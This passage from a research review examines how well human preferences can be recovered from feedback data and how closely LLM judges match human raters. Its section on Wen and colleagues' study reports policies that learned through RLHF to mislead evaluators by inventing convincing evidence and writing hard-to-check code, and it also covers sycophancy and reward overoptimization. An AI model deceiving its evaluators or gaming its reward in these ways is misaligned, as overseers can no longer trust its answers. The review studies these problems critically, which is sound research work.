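The features predict choices fairly well. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.67 on average across seven datasets, while a reward model with 3 billion parameters scored 0.77. The preferences varied a great deal between datasets. On LMArena, where people compare chatbots on their own questions, refusing a request lowered an answer's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points, while in Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, engaging with violent or illegal requests lowered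 it by 14 points.

The preferences raters can express depend on how the dataset's creators generated the answers. Participants in two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, received the same instruction, to talk with the model about their values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mostly in style and in whether they engaged with the subject. Community Alignment's answers came from one model, which was asked for several answers with diverse values, and these differed more in content, such as whether they discussed the environment. A researcher who recovered criteria from both datasets might conclude that the two groups cared about different things, when they had been choosing between different kinds of answers.

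In ARGO, Sodhi and colleagues trained a reward model on the choices of each of two populations, then searched for rubrics that matched each model. Population A resembled ordinary ChatGPT users, and population B consisted of experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. A leading rubric for population A put relevance and usable output first, and described concrete deliverables as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It also described a preference for answers that accept the user's premise and confidently confirm the user's view. A leading rubric for population B favored short refusals and answers that gave exactly what was requested, without a menu of options. It penalized made-up details and false claims of having done something, such as sending an email.

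These rubrics are a useful warning about what a policy might learn from each reward model. Sodhi and colleagues point out that optimizing for the first reward model could make a chatbot more flattering and more willing to guess. The rubrics are weaker evidence that experts and ordinary users have different tastes, because the two groups saw different prompts and answers. Having both groups judge the same pairs would separate the effect of taste from the effect of the prompts and answers.

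### Why a reward model is easier to describe than its users

Sodhi and colleagues also searched for rubrics using population A's choices directly, without a reward model. Rubrics trained on the reward model's labels were about 76% accurate on new pairs, compared with about 64% for those trained on the raw choices. The researchers suggest that the reward model smooths out noise in people's choices, making the underlying pattern easier for a rubric to capture.

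They do not specify which labels they used to score the second group of rubrics, and the gap means different things depending on the answer. Suppose they scored each group against the kind of labels it had trained on. Then the gap could appear even if the rubrics were equally good. If a rubric agrees with the reward model on 76% of pairs, the reward model agrees with users on 77%, and the disagreements are unrelated, the rubric will agree with users on

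0.76 · 0.77 + 0.24 · 0.23 ≈ 0.64

The second term covers pairs where the rubric and the user both disagree with the reward model and therefore agree with each other. The 77% is an assumption chosen to show that noise alone could produce a gap this large.

If they scored both groups against the reward model, the gap would show that raw choices are a worse guide to the reward model's scores. Noise could still be the cause, since random errors make it harder to tell good rubrics from bad ones during the search. But a rubric might also score lower because it captured something about users that the reward model had missed.

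Neither interpretation would show that the rubrics trained on the reward model describe users better. To find out, researchers would have to score both groups of rubrics against new human choices. If the smoothing explanation is right, the rubrics trained on the reward model should score higher there too.

A reward model may also be more regular than its users for reasons unrelated to them. It starts as a language model already trained on a huge amount of text, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces some of a reward model's biases to that earlier training. The judge that applies the rubric is also a language model, and if it shares some of these biases, it will reproduce them easily. A rubric could then gain accuracy by describing what the two models have in common. This matters when a reward model stands in for people, because the parts of its behavior that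 are easiest to put into words need not be the parts it learned from human raters.

### Predicting a choice, causing it and explaining it

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that the student liked Brown's small classes, but a preference for names that come earlier in the alphabet would explain the choice equally well.

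A feature predicts choices if it tends to accompany the chosen option. It causes them if changing only that feature would change what people choose. An explanation gives the consideration that led to the choice, which may differ from both the predictive and the causal features. For example, a long answer might win because its length makes it seem well informed. Length would then be a cause, but a reader explaining the choice would truthfully say that the answer seemed well informed.

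Principles can predict raters' choices without explaining them, as one of Findeis and colleagues' applications shows. Raters born in one region had ranked the model Mistral 7B unusually high in PRISM. To find out why, the researchers took 30 pairs in which these raters had preferred Mistral's answer to another model's. The recovered principles suggested that the raters liked conciseness. But Mistral's answer won every pair, so any trait that reliably distinguished its answers would have fitted the choices equally well. The researchers also tested the principles on the same pairs they had used to find them. Conciseness is a reasonable hypothesis, but Findeis and colleagues warn that their method does not show what caused the choices.

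Researchers can test what causes a preference by editing the answers. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this with reward models. They gave GPT-4o pairs of answers, told it which answer in each pair the reward model had scored higher, and had it name behaviors that might explain the difference. Another model then added each behavior to the lower-scoring answer and removed it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. An explanation passed both tests if the first edit raised the score and the second lowered it.

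For one reward model, GPT-4o's explanations predicted the original preference 75% of the time, but only 36% passed both tests. If edits moved scores up or down at random, about a quarter would pass both. He et al. then trained a much smaller model to write explanations, rewarding ones that had passed. Its explanations predicted the preference 92% of the time, and 48% passed both tests.

Predicting the preference was easier than passing the editing tests, partly because the model that wrote each explanation had been shown which answer won. An explanation can reveal the winner by naming something that only the winning answer contains. Failing an editing test does not prove that the behavior was irrelevant, because the editing model may have made the change badly or altered something else that mattered. Still, more than half of even the best explanations failed at least one of these tests, so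 an explanation that predicts well should not be treated as the cause of a preference without an editing test.

People could also judge edited answers, but having already seen the original may affect their second judgment. Neither Findeis and colleagues nor Movva and colleagues ran such a test on people.

In Community Alignment, answers that emphasized sustainability had a predicted win rate 34 points lower than other answers. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability mostly had nothing to do with the question, so raters were probably rejecting irrelevant material. Hostility to environmental concerns seems less likely, since about three-quarters of the raters described their politics as center or left. Adding a paragraph on sustainability to answers about gardening, and separately to answers about recycling, would help show which explanation is right.

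A feature can matter for training even if it did not cause the raters' choices. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 LMArena pairs in which refusal was most prominent. A reward model trained on the altered data got 46% of the questions right on a safety test where guessing gives 25%, while one trained on the original labels got 9%. Reversing the labels may be enough for a developer who wants a safer model, but it doesn't explain why people voted against refusals, which a researcher studying what people value would need to know.

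### Can people confirm the recovered criteria?

One way to check recovered criteria is to compare them with the reasons raters give. Some raters in Community Alignment had written down why they preferred an answer, and Movva and colleagues compared 5,000 of these explanations with the features their method had found in the same pairs. A language model judged that 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33% for four inactive features picked at random. The method is finding things that people mention, although the 33% match rate for inactive features shows that many matches are loose.

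However, people's ratings do not always match the reasons they give. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1,396 PRISM participants, who had said how much they cared about qualities such as factuality and creativity before rating any answers. The researchers built a simple text measurement for each quality and compared answers to the same prompt. Participants who gave a quality high priority did not favor answers that scored higher on its measurement, but they did favor answers from models that other participants considered strong on that quality.

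The participants' stated priorities were therefore informative, but more general than the measurements. The survey had not asked about length, formatting or refusal language, yet these were at least as closely related to the ratings as the measurements built for the qualities it did cover. More specific statements were a better guide. Participants who asked for shorter answers in their written feedback gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more.

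Suppose a method indicates that raters reward length, but the raters say they care about facts. Both could be right if people judge how informative an answer is partly by its length, so the raters' denial would not refute the recovered criterion. Their agreement would not confirm it either, because people sometimes accept a plausible account of their preferences that doesn't predict what they prefer.

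In one version of an experiment by Wojtowicz and colleagues, people made 20 choices between movies. After each choice, the system displayed guesses about their tastes, such as how much they liked emotional depth, and they could confirm or remove each guess. The researchers then built two profiles of each person, one from the choices alone and one that also used these corrections. People clearly preferred the second profile, but it predicted their other choices no better, with an estimated change of −0.7 percentage points. They may have liked it because it repeated what they had just told the system.

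The same procedure did improve predictions for moral dilemmas, by 4.5 points, so people's corrections can contain information about their choices. But their approval of a profile does not show whether the profile predicts those choices. Researchers who recover criteria from human feedback therefore need to test the criteria on new choices as well as ask people whether they seem right.

### Has anyone reverse engineered human preferences?

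*Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (Alazraki et al., 2025) trained a model on judges' scores, and the gains carried over to judges not used in training. This is good evidence that the model learned something that several judges reward. The paper's claim that human preferences can be reverse engineered requires two further steps.

One step is to infer what people prefer from what judges prefer. A gain across several judges may reflect something people like or a weakness the judges share. Success with more judges cannot show which, since the deceptive answers from Liu and colleagues' policies also did well with a second judge.

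Being able to raise a score is also different from knowing what the score rewards. Kim and Seo's formula at least lists the features it combines. A model that has learned to earn high scores stores that knowledge in its weights, so someone would still have to work out which features of its output matter. Even then, they would learn only how to raise the score, which may involve only a small part of what the judge considers.

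The methods that start from human choices can more justifiably be called studies of human preferences. So far, they have had moderate success, mostly in prediction. In Clifford and colleagues' tests, recovered principles reproduced about 65% of choices, compared with 50% for guessing, and some of that accuracy came from the judge. Movva and colleagues' features achieved about two-thirds of a reward model's improvement over guessing, although a few readable features are unlikely to capture everything.

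A stronger test would be to recover a criterion from one group's choices, edit new answers to score higher or lower on it, and predict how a second group's choices would change. If the criterion came from an LLM judge, the second group would have to be people. Accurate predictions would show that the criterion influences human choices, even if those people described their reasons differently.

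## Tests of judge-based training against real people

The most direct way to test an LLM judge is to run the same training twice, once on the judge's preference labels and once on people's, and have people assess the resulting policies. This is expensive because the researcher has to buy the human labels that the judge was meant to replace. The result also depends on whether the researcher compares training methods or the policies themselves. AlpacaFarm ran this test in 2023. Its simulator correctly showed which training method worked best, but it also produced a policy that people liked no better than the one it started from.

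### The AlpacaFarm experiment

Dubois and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B, a small Meta model, to follow instructions using 10,000 demonstrations. This starting policy then wrote pairs of answers to 10,000 new instructions. Crowdworkers chose the better answer in each pair for about $3,000 in total, and simulated raters did the same for about $60.

Dubois and colleagues gave the simulator 13 raters to imitate disagreement between people. Each rater was a different prompt to GPT-4, ChatGPT or an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. They varied the prompts' format and worked examples, and in two prompts they told GPT-4 to prefer longer or shorter answers. They also flipped 25% of the simulated labels at random to imitate people who contradict themselves.

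They then ran several training methods on both sets of labels, including proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Expert iteration trains the policy to imitate the best of n answers to each new instruction. The simplest method trains the policy to imitate the preferred answer in each labeled pair. Every policy answered 805 test instructions, and graders compared its answers with those of text-davinci-003. People graded the policies trained on human labels, while the simulated raters, now without the random flips, graded the policies trained in simulation.

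| System | Win rate, trained and graded in simulation | Win rate, trained and graded by people |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-n | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| 52,000 demonstrations, no preference labels | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Starting policy | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Imitating preferred answers | 36.6% | 37.9% |

The two rankings have a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match. Dubois and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.98 across all their systems, including GPT-4 and other models they had not trained. The higher figure is weaker evidence about training because the added models were the same in both rankings and only the graders differed. Even a crude judge could also rank GPT-4 above the original LLaMA 7B.

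The 0.94 comes from only six systems, two of which used no preference labels. The other four ranked in the same order in simulation and with people, which would happen by chance one time in 24. This is good but not overwhelming evidence that the simulator can rank methods.

The simulator was less reliable about how much each method helped. PPO gained 10.1 points over the starting policy in simulation, close to the 10.8 points it gained when people judged. But expert iteration gained 5.2 points in simulation and 1.4 when people judged. Imitating preferred answers made almost no difference in simulation, but people judged the policy 6.4 points worse. Each win rate has a margin of error of nearly 2 points, so only the last discrepancy is large. Still, some simulation results, such as Asghari and colleagues' estimate of how many labels their method saves, depend on the size of the gains rather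 than the ranking of methods. AlpacaFarm gave every method the same 10,000 pairs, so its success does not support such estimates.

### Why the simulator needed wrong labels

The best single GPT-4 prompt would have been a slightly better stand-in than the 13 raters by the usual measure of a judge's quality, agreement with people. It matched the majority choice of three crowdworkers on 68% of pairs, compared with 65% for the 13 raters and 66% for another crowdworker.

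A single GPT-4 prompt was a worse stand-in for human feedback than the full simulator for studying training. With human labels, Dubois and colleagues saw overoptimization, in which further optimization lowers the win rate, and the full simulator reproduced it. With labels from the single prompt, the win rate kept rising. A researcher relying on that prompt would have greatly overestimated how long developers can safely optimize. They would also have concluded, contrary to the human results, that picking the best of 1,024 answers works much better than PPO.

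The main difference was consistency. A single person's label disagreed with the majority of three others about 35% of the time. The figure was 10% for the GPT-4 prompt, 26% for the 13 raters, and 43% once a quarter of those raters' labels had been flipped.

Random flips weaken a preference without reversing it. If the simulated raters choose answer A with probability p, then after flipping a quarter of the labels

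P(label favors A) = 0.75 · p + 0.25 · (1 − p) = 0.25 + 0.5 · p

Flipping 25% of the labels at random turns an 80% preference for A into a 65% preference and leaves an even split unchanged. Any answer that won more than half the time still does, so with unlimited labels a reward model would rank every pair as before. But the lead over an even split is halved, so detecting a close preference takes about four times as many labels. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the score gap in this example shrinks from 1.39 to 0.62, and even the strongest preference gives a gap of no more than 1.10 after flipping.

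When labels are limited, a reward model can fit some of these flips as if they were real preferences. If several flipped labels happen to favor answers that end with a question, the model may learn to reward that ending. The policy can then exploit this by ending its answers with questions. Random label errors thus become systematic errors in the reward model, which is probably why they cause overoptimization even though independent noise in the final scores would not.

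When Dubois and colleagues tested the two kinds of variability separately, flipping labels from the single GPT-4 prompt produced overoptimization, but using 13 different raters without flips did not. They also tried flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and chose 25% because it was the lowest rate at which overoptimization appeared, so the simulator's match with people on this point is partly a result of tuning. The result shows that label noise can produce the human pattern, but a stronger test would have set the noise rate from people's measured inconsistency and then checked whether overoptimization followed.

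Like the errors of the "mistake" teacher in *RIME*, the flips are also as likely to reverse an obvious choice as a close one, whereas people probably contradict themselves mostly on close choices.

Adding random errors to a judge's labels can bring them closer to people's preferences when the judge is too consistent, but it cannot correct a judge that prefers the wrong answer. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) calls AI labels biased whenever the judge's probability of choosing an answer differs from people's. Suppose 70% of people prefer A and a judge always picks A. Flipping a random quarter of its labels lowers its probability of choosing A from 100% to 75%, much closer to people's. If the judge always picks B instead, the flips raise A's probability from 0 to 25%, and the labels still favor B.

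### The more faithful simulator trained the worse policy

Dubois and colleagues also had people grade policies trained on simulated labels, again against text-davinci-003.

| Policy | Source of labels | Win rate with people |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | People | 55% |
| Best of 16 answers | People | 51% |
| PPO | One GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| Starting policy | None | 44% |
| PPO | 13 simulated raters, 25% of labels flipped | 43% |

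The simulator that best reproduced human training dynamics produced the worst policy in the table. The noise in its labels explains both results. It made the reward model less accurate, which let overoptimization appear as it does with people, and it meant the policy was trained on a worse estimate of what people like. The consistent GPT-4 labels were easier for the reward model to learn, and the policy improved by 6 points. It still finished 5 points behind the policy trained on human labels. Those labels were noisy too, but their errors were scattered around people's preferences rather than GPT-4's.

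Simulated raters found a 10-point gain from PPO, but people saw no gain in the policy trained in simulation. PPO trained on human labels gained about 11 points, so the simulated result was accurate for the method even though it was wrong for that policy. If Dubois and colleagues had asked people only about the simulation-trained policy, they might have concluded that PPO doesn't work. Checking a simulated finding about a method therefore requires repeating the training with human labels.

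Dubois and colleagues list several limits. Their instructions were simple and needed only one reply, every policy started from LLaMA 7B, and a small group of crowdworkers supplied all the human judgments. The crowdworkers chose the longer answer 62% of the time and the answer with a list 69% of the time. The simulated raters did so at similar rates, 64% and 63%, but they also favored whichever answer came first and answers written by their own underlying model. Randomizing the order corrected for the first bias. The simulator also depended on models much more capable than the one being trained, which a developer working on the most capable models would not have.

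Training settings did not carry over well from simulated to human feedback either. Dubois and colleagues chose a KL penalty of 0.02 for PPO with human labels and 0.002 with simulated ones, because the two reward models scored answers on different scales. Noise may have contributed, since it narrows the spread of scores, which strengthens the effect of a given penalty.

People gave LLaMA 7B trained with PPO a higher win rate than ChatGPT, 55.1% to 52.9%, while the simulated raters put ChatGPT well ahead. Both kinds of rater preferred longer answers, and Dubois and colleagues had told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters. They consider the simulated ranking more sensible here. Human ratings are the standard for measuring what people prefer, but in one experiment they don't necessarily show which model is more capable.

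### Do judge labels train equally good policies?

In 2023, Lee and colleagues trained one policy on an AI judge's labels and another on human labels, then had people assess both. On summaries, people preferred the judge-trained policy to the starting policy 71% of the time and the human-trained policy 73% of the time. On helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. When people compared the two trained policies directly, they preferred the judge-trained one 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on dialogue.

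The two trained policies were equally popular but had learned different things. In a third task, people marked each answer as harmless or harmful. They found 88% of the judge-trained policy's answers harmless, compared with 76% for the human-trained policy and 64% for the starting policy. A developer would be pleased with that result, but a researcher using the judge to estimate how much human feedback improves harmlessness would have put the gain at 24 percentage points instead of 12.

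Both trained policies also wrote longer answers than the starting policy, which may have raised their win rates. If people favor longer answers regardless of what made them longer, the two policies could have similar win rates partly because of length. Comparing the two policies directly reduces this problem somewhat, because both had moved toward longer answers.

Lee and colleagues also tested a judge the same size as the policy, which is closer to the case AlpacaFarm left open. On summaries, people preferred the trained policy to the starting one 68% of the time, only slightly less than with the larger judge. When a judge scored answers directly, without a reward model, this rose to 74%. At least on these tasks, a judge can therefore train a policy that people like without being much more capable than that policy. Training on human and AI labels together did no better than training on human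 labels alone.

A study can compare sources of labels without showing what people think of the resulting policies. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) tested a probe, a small classifier that labels pairs from a model's internal activity, trained on 500 labeled pairs. On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, the probe predicted human choices 57 to 62% of the time. Five prompted judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, predicted them about half the time, no better than guessing.

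However, Galatolo and Beloucif used Qwen 2.5 14B to judge the policies they trained with the probe's labels. A newer Qwen model of the same size had predicted human choices on that dataset only 47% of the time. The judge may be better at comparing whole policies than at predicting individual choices, but the labeling results are a reason to have people compare the policies as well.

### Small human checks on judge-trained policies

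In some recent papers, researchers train a policy only on a judge's scores and then ask people whether it improved. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) built their reward without human preference labels. GPT-5 wrote a rubric for each prompt before training. During training, a Qwen model checked each answer against the rubric and gave it an overall grade, while short programs checked countable requirements such as length.

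The human check used 150 prompts from three public benchmarks, with answers to each from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model before and after training. Three people and four model judges compared the answers without labels showing which version of the model had produced them. Each model judge compared every pair in both orders.

| Majority verdict | Trained policy better | Tie | Starting policy better |
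|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | 50.7% | 40.7% | 8.7% |
| Four model judges | 63.3% | 23.3% | 13.3% |

People preferred the trained policy less often than the model judges did, mainly because they called more ties. Among the pairs with a winner, people favored the trained policy 85% of the time and the judges favored it 83% of the time. The ties are not quite comparable, because a model judge also counted as undecided if its verdict changed with the order of the pair. Even so, this is reasonable evidence that the policy had learned more than tricks that work only on judges. The policies that learned to deceive gpt-oss-120b would probably not have passed such a test.

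Weng and colleagues describe the comparison as a diagnostic check. The three people were unpaid volunteers from the project's circle, with no special training, and they assessed only one of the four policies in the study. That policy started weak, scoring 2.7 on a benchmark where another starting policy scored 30.6, so it had plenty of room to improve. The experiment also had no policy trained on human labels. People liked the result of training on this judge, but training on people's own choices might have produced something they liked more, or something quite different.

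Other recent checks are about as small. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), two people judged 100 replies from each model against what the person in the original conversation had said. The real reply is a useful reference because it doesn't depend on how weak the starting policy was.

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), LLM judges supplied both the reward and the final scores, so the three authors checked the final judge by rating the harmfulness of 150 responses themselves, without seeing the judge's scores or which model had written each response. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.786 between the judge and the authors and 0.807 among the authors. The judge ranked the responses about as the authors did but tended to rate some groups of responses as less harmful than they did. The authors therefore trust the judge to show whether harm rose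 or fell during training, but not how much harm there was.

This is a better check than an old test set because the responses came from the trained models. But three authors applied the same written definitions as the judge, so they can only confirm that it follows those definitions, not that users would classify the responses the same way.

### When people approve wrong answers

All these tests take people's verdicts as the standard, but a policy might also learn to fool people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this using two tasks with known right answers, so they could measure separately how often a policy was right and how often people thought it was.

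In the reading task, the policy received a question about a long passage, chose one of two answers and argued for it. Evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, the policy wrote a program, and students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The evaluators earned more for correct decisions and did not know whether an answer came from the policy before or after training.

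The training used stand-ins for these evaluators. For the reading task, one reward model was trained on earlier human judgments of similar arguments, and another on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. For programming, Wen and colleagues wrote a script that rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests of each problem, because students in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own. The script's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators', almost as high as the 0.63 between evaluators.

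| Training reward | Change in answers people approved | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. In the reading task, the trained policies invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. In the programming task, they wrote code that was harder to read and often passed the evaluators' own tests while failing others. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless.

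Wen and colleagues described this as the unintended result of a standard RLHF pipeline. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that description. They had planned to build on the work, but when they read the code, they found that the reward models in the reading task received only the question, the possible answers and the policy's argument. Without the passage, the reward models could reward an argument for sounding right but had no way to check it.

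The policy could rarely check the answer either, because the code cut each passage to about a tenth of its average length. GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. Without that information, a policy can learn to sound right but not to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the policy chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

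They then reran the reading task with the general reward model and gave both models the full passage. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, had the policy reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's prompt. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had fallen from about 52% to 50% in the original setup.

This rerun does not isolate the missing text as the cause. When Chandna and colleagues shortened the passages again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell. They attribute the original pattern entirely to the missing information, but this result suggests that the choice of model or prompts also mattered. They also did not repeat the human study. A rising reward with flat accuracy is what we would expect if a policy were learning to persuade, and only new evaluators could show whether it was.

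Wen and colleagues reply that they deliberately built the flaws into the reward to study the effects of flawed supervision. They still call the deception unintended, because they had not told the policy to deceive anyone or rewarded it for doing so. They argue that hiding the passage from the reward model is realistic, because people with little time can't check a long article, and that many developers shorten their training text to save computing power.

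The point about time is partly valid. The passages average about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, and a typical reader reads perhaps 700 words in three minutes. But the evaluators, unlike the reward model, could still search the passage for a suspicious quotation. In the earlier work that Wen and colleagues cite as a precedent, human judges without the full text had help, such as a tool that verified quotations. A rater's lack of time also doesn't justify hiding most of the passage from the policy. The paper didn't mention these choices, which a reader would not expect in a pipeline described as standard.

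The objections are weaker for programming. The experiment's code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Chandna and colleagues ran no new training on this task, but they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect.

The human results are not in dispute. Policies trained against stand-ins persuaded real people to accept more wrong answers, so a higher approval rate does not prove that a policy has improved. The reading experiments don't establish how often this happens when the policy and the rater have the information they need. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can reward policies for misleading people, and question only whether these experiments measure how much this happens in practice. Fluri has since joined Gupta, Nutter and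 colleagues in arguing, in *Position* (2026), that many studies of misaligned behavior need stronger evidence before they can support critical safety decisions.

The dispute also adds a requirement that agreement rates don't measure, which is that a stand-in should see as much as the person would. A reward model trained on human choices may still behave unlike a person if it sees less. To test whether the reading result holds, someone would need to repeat the training with full passages and then have people evaluate the new policy's answers under the original time limit.

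## How closely judges match people, and how stable people's preferences are

Few researchers can afford to repeat their training with human labels. It is much cheaper to show people and a judge the same fixed pairs of answers and report how often the judge agrees with the people.

As the earlier example with quality and flattery showed, this average can hide a large difference on the feature a study is about. The difference is even easier to miss when few pairs involve that feature. If one pair in ten compares a flattering answer with a plain one, a judge that agrees with people on 50% of those pairs and 75% of the rest still agrees with them on 72.5% overall.

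### Answers altered in one respect

Researchers can avoid this problem by building pairs that differ mainly in one feature. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* for length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to each, adding more of the feature. Rewriting can change other things too, so they had the model rewrite the result again without the feature and compared the two rewrites. Three people judged each pair by majority vote. Three prompted judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and four reward models judged the same pairs.

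The questions in the sycophancy test expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" The prompted judges chose the more sycophantic answer about 75 to 85% of the time, and people chose it about half the time. The true gap may be somewhat smaller, because the judges had to pick an answer while people could call a tie, which the paper counts as not choosing the sycophantic answer. But with ties split evenly, they would explain a 25-point gap only if half of people's verdicts were ties and people never preferred the plain answer.

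The reward models chose the sycophantic answer about as often as people did, but they disagreed with the human majority on about 41% of the individual pairs. They disagreed with people more than half the time on jargon and vagueness, but only about 13 to 15% of the time on lists.

How strongly people seem to like a feature also depends on the pairs they see. In a sample of the reward models' training data, raters chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other answer had none. List formatting was much more strongly linked to people's choices in the altered pairs, perhaps because little else differed and the list stood out.

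These differences make it risky to correct a judge by simply penalizing a feature that sounds bad. When Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained a reward model to reject altered answers, its disagreement with people fell by 17 points on jargon and 23 on vagueness. But disagreement on sycophancy rose from 41% to 44%, because the original model already chose sycophantic answers slightly less often than people did.

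### Forum advice and citations

Altered pairs can test only the features that researchers think of. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, looked for other features with the sparse-autoencoder method that Movva and colleagues had applied to human choices. On 27,734 pairs from three datasets of chatbot answers, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash agreed with people roughly 70% of the time. But all three judges favored answers that emphasized concrete structures and measurable processes, while people tended to prefer answers that emphasized flexibility and accepting uncertainty. GPT-5.1 also chose answers from OpenAI's own models 12 percentage points more often than people did.

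The researchers then had GPT-5.1 compare 10,418 pairs of Reddit comments from forums on legal advice and academic life. Agreement with Reddit users fell to about 30%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. On the academic forum, users preferred short, informal comments, while GPT-5.1 preferred long, formal ones. On the legal forum, users were more favorable to comments that suggested lawsuits or surveillance equipment, while GPT-5.1 preferred ones that clarified the facts or described formal procedures.

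Some of this difference is believable, since forum voters may reward a joke or a blunt opinion that a judge looking for the better answer would reject. But the same analysis surprisingly suggests that users rated automated replies highly, and accidentally reversing the human labels would also produce agreement well below 50%. The 30% figure therefore needs replication before anyone treats it as a measure of how people's tastes differ from the judge's.

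Judges and people can also differ because they have different information. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) studied answers to scientific questions in two datasets, SciArena and ResearchQA. The human raters could open the cited sources, but the four judges could not. The study estimated how much each feature of an answer changed the answer's chance of being preferred, with the other features held constant.

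In ResearchQA, some answers cited sources missing from the reference list or listed references that the text never cited. A one-standard-deviation increase in these mismatches lowered an answer's chance of winning with people by 10 points but had no comparable effect with the judges. But when Hou and colleagues deliberately shuffled the words in reference titles or changed publication years, all four judges became less likely to choose the answer. However, wrong years in the past reduced their preference for an answer more than years in the future, which are obviously impossible. This suggests that the judges respond to how a reference looks, but it doesn't show that they assess its validity.

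### Stories that readers could not agree on

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports one of the largest disagreements between a judge and people. Seven students of English and psychology compared 60 pairs of short stories, each with one story from a model trained to reason at length and one from a model without that training. The judge, which combined several language models, scored each story from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as empathy and engagement, and favored the story with the higher average.

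| Reasoning model and its rival | Readers' votes for the reasoning model | Pairs in which the judge chose it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (automatic effort) and GPT-4o | 60.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) and GPT-4o | 62.9% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 95.0% |
| All pairs | 55.2% | 98.3% |

The two columns measure different things, which exaggerates the contrast. If 60% of readers preferred GPT-5's story in every pair, a judge that always picked the majority's favorite would choose GPT-5 every time. The GPT-5 results alone are therefore compatible with a judge that perfectly predicts which story most readers prefer. The DeepSeek results are harder to explain this way, because readers leaned toward V3 and the judge almost always chose R1. On those 20 pairs, the judge's choice matched readers' overall preference only 30% of the time. The confidence interval for readers' votes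 runs from 27% to 58%, so they may have had no real preference between the two DeepSeek models, but then the judge's strong preference for R1 would still not match theirs.

The researchers had earlier compared this judge's scores with average human ratings on 97 older stories and found a correlation of 0.64. Some of those stories were plainly better than others, because they included work by people and by much weaker models. All the new stories came from strong models, so the judge may be of little use for choosing between them, even if it can tell a good story from a bad one.

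Sentence length explains part of the judge's preference. Stories with shorter sentences received higher engagement scores (a correlation of −0.70), and GPT-5's sentences were on average 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's. But R1 and V3 wrote sentences of nearly the same length, so something else must explain the judge's preference for R1.

### Do judges like longer answers more than people do?

Researchers often warn that LLM judges favor long answers. For a stand-in, this matters mainly if judges favor them more than people do, and studies disagree on whether they do.

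*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, found that judges on average favor longer answers more than people do. GPT-4o-mini's preference for the longer answer was 11.3 points stronger than people's, and Llama 3.3 70B's was 9.9 points stronger. But two small models, Qwen2.5 7B and Phi-4-mini, favored longer answers about 2 points less than people did. When people called a tie and a judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer 69% of the time. On spoken dialogue, *MTalk-Bench* (2025) measured a bias toward longer answers of 17.3% for judges and 12.9% for people.

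Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, found the opposite with six judges. They used 2,780 answers with human scores from a benchmark called BigGen Bench and 5,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. Their model assumes that

judge's score = β · (people's score) + γ · (features of the answer)

A negative γ for length means the judge scores long answers lower than people's preferences would predict. It was negative for every judge on both datasets, from −0.39 to −0.83 on BigGen Bench and from −0.54 to −2.05 on Chatbot Arena.

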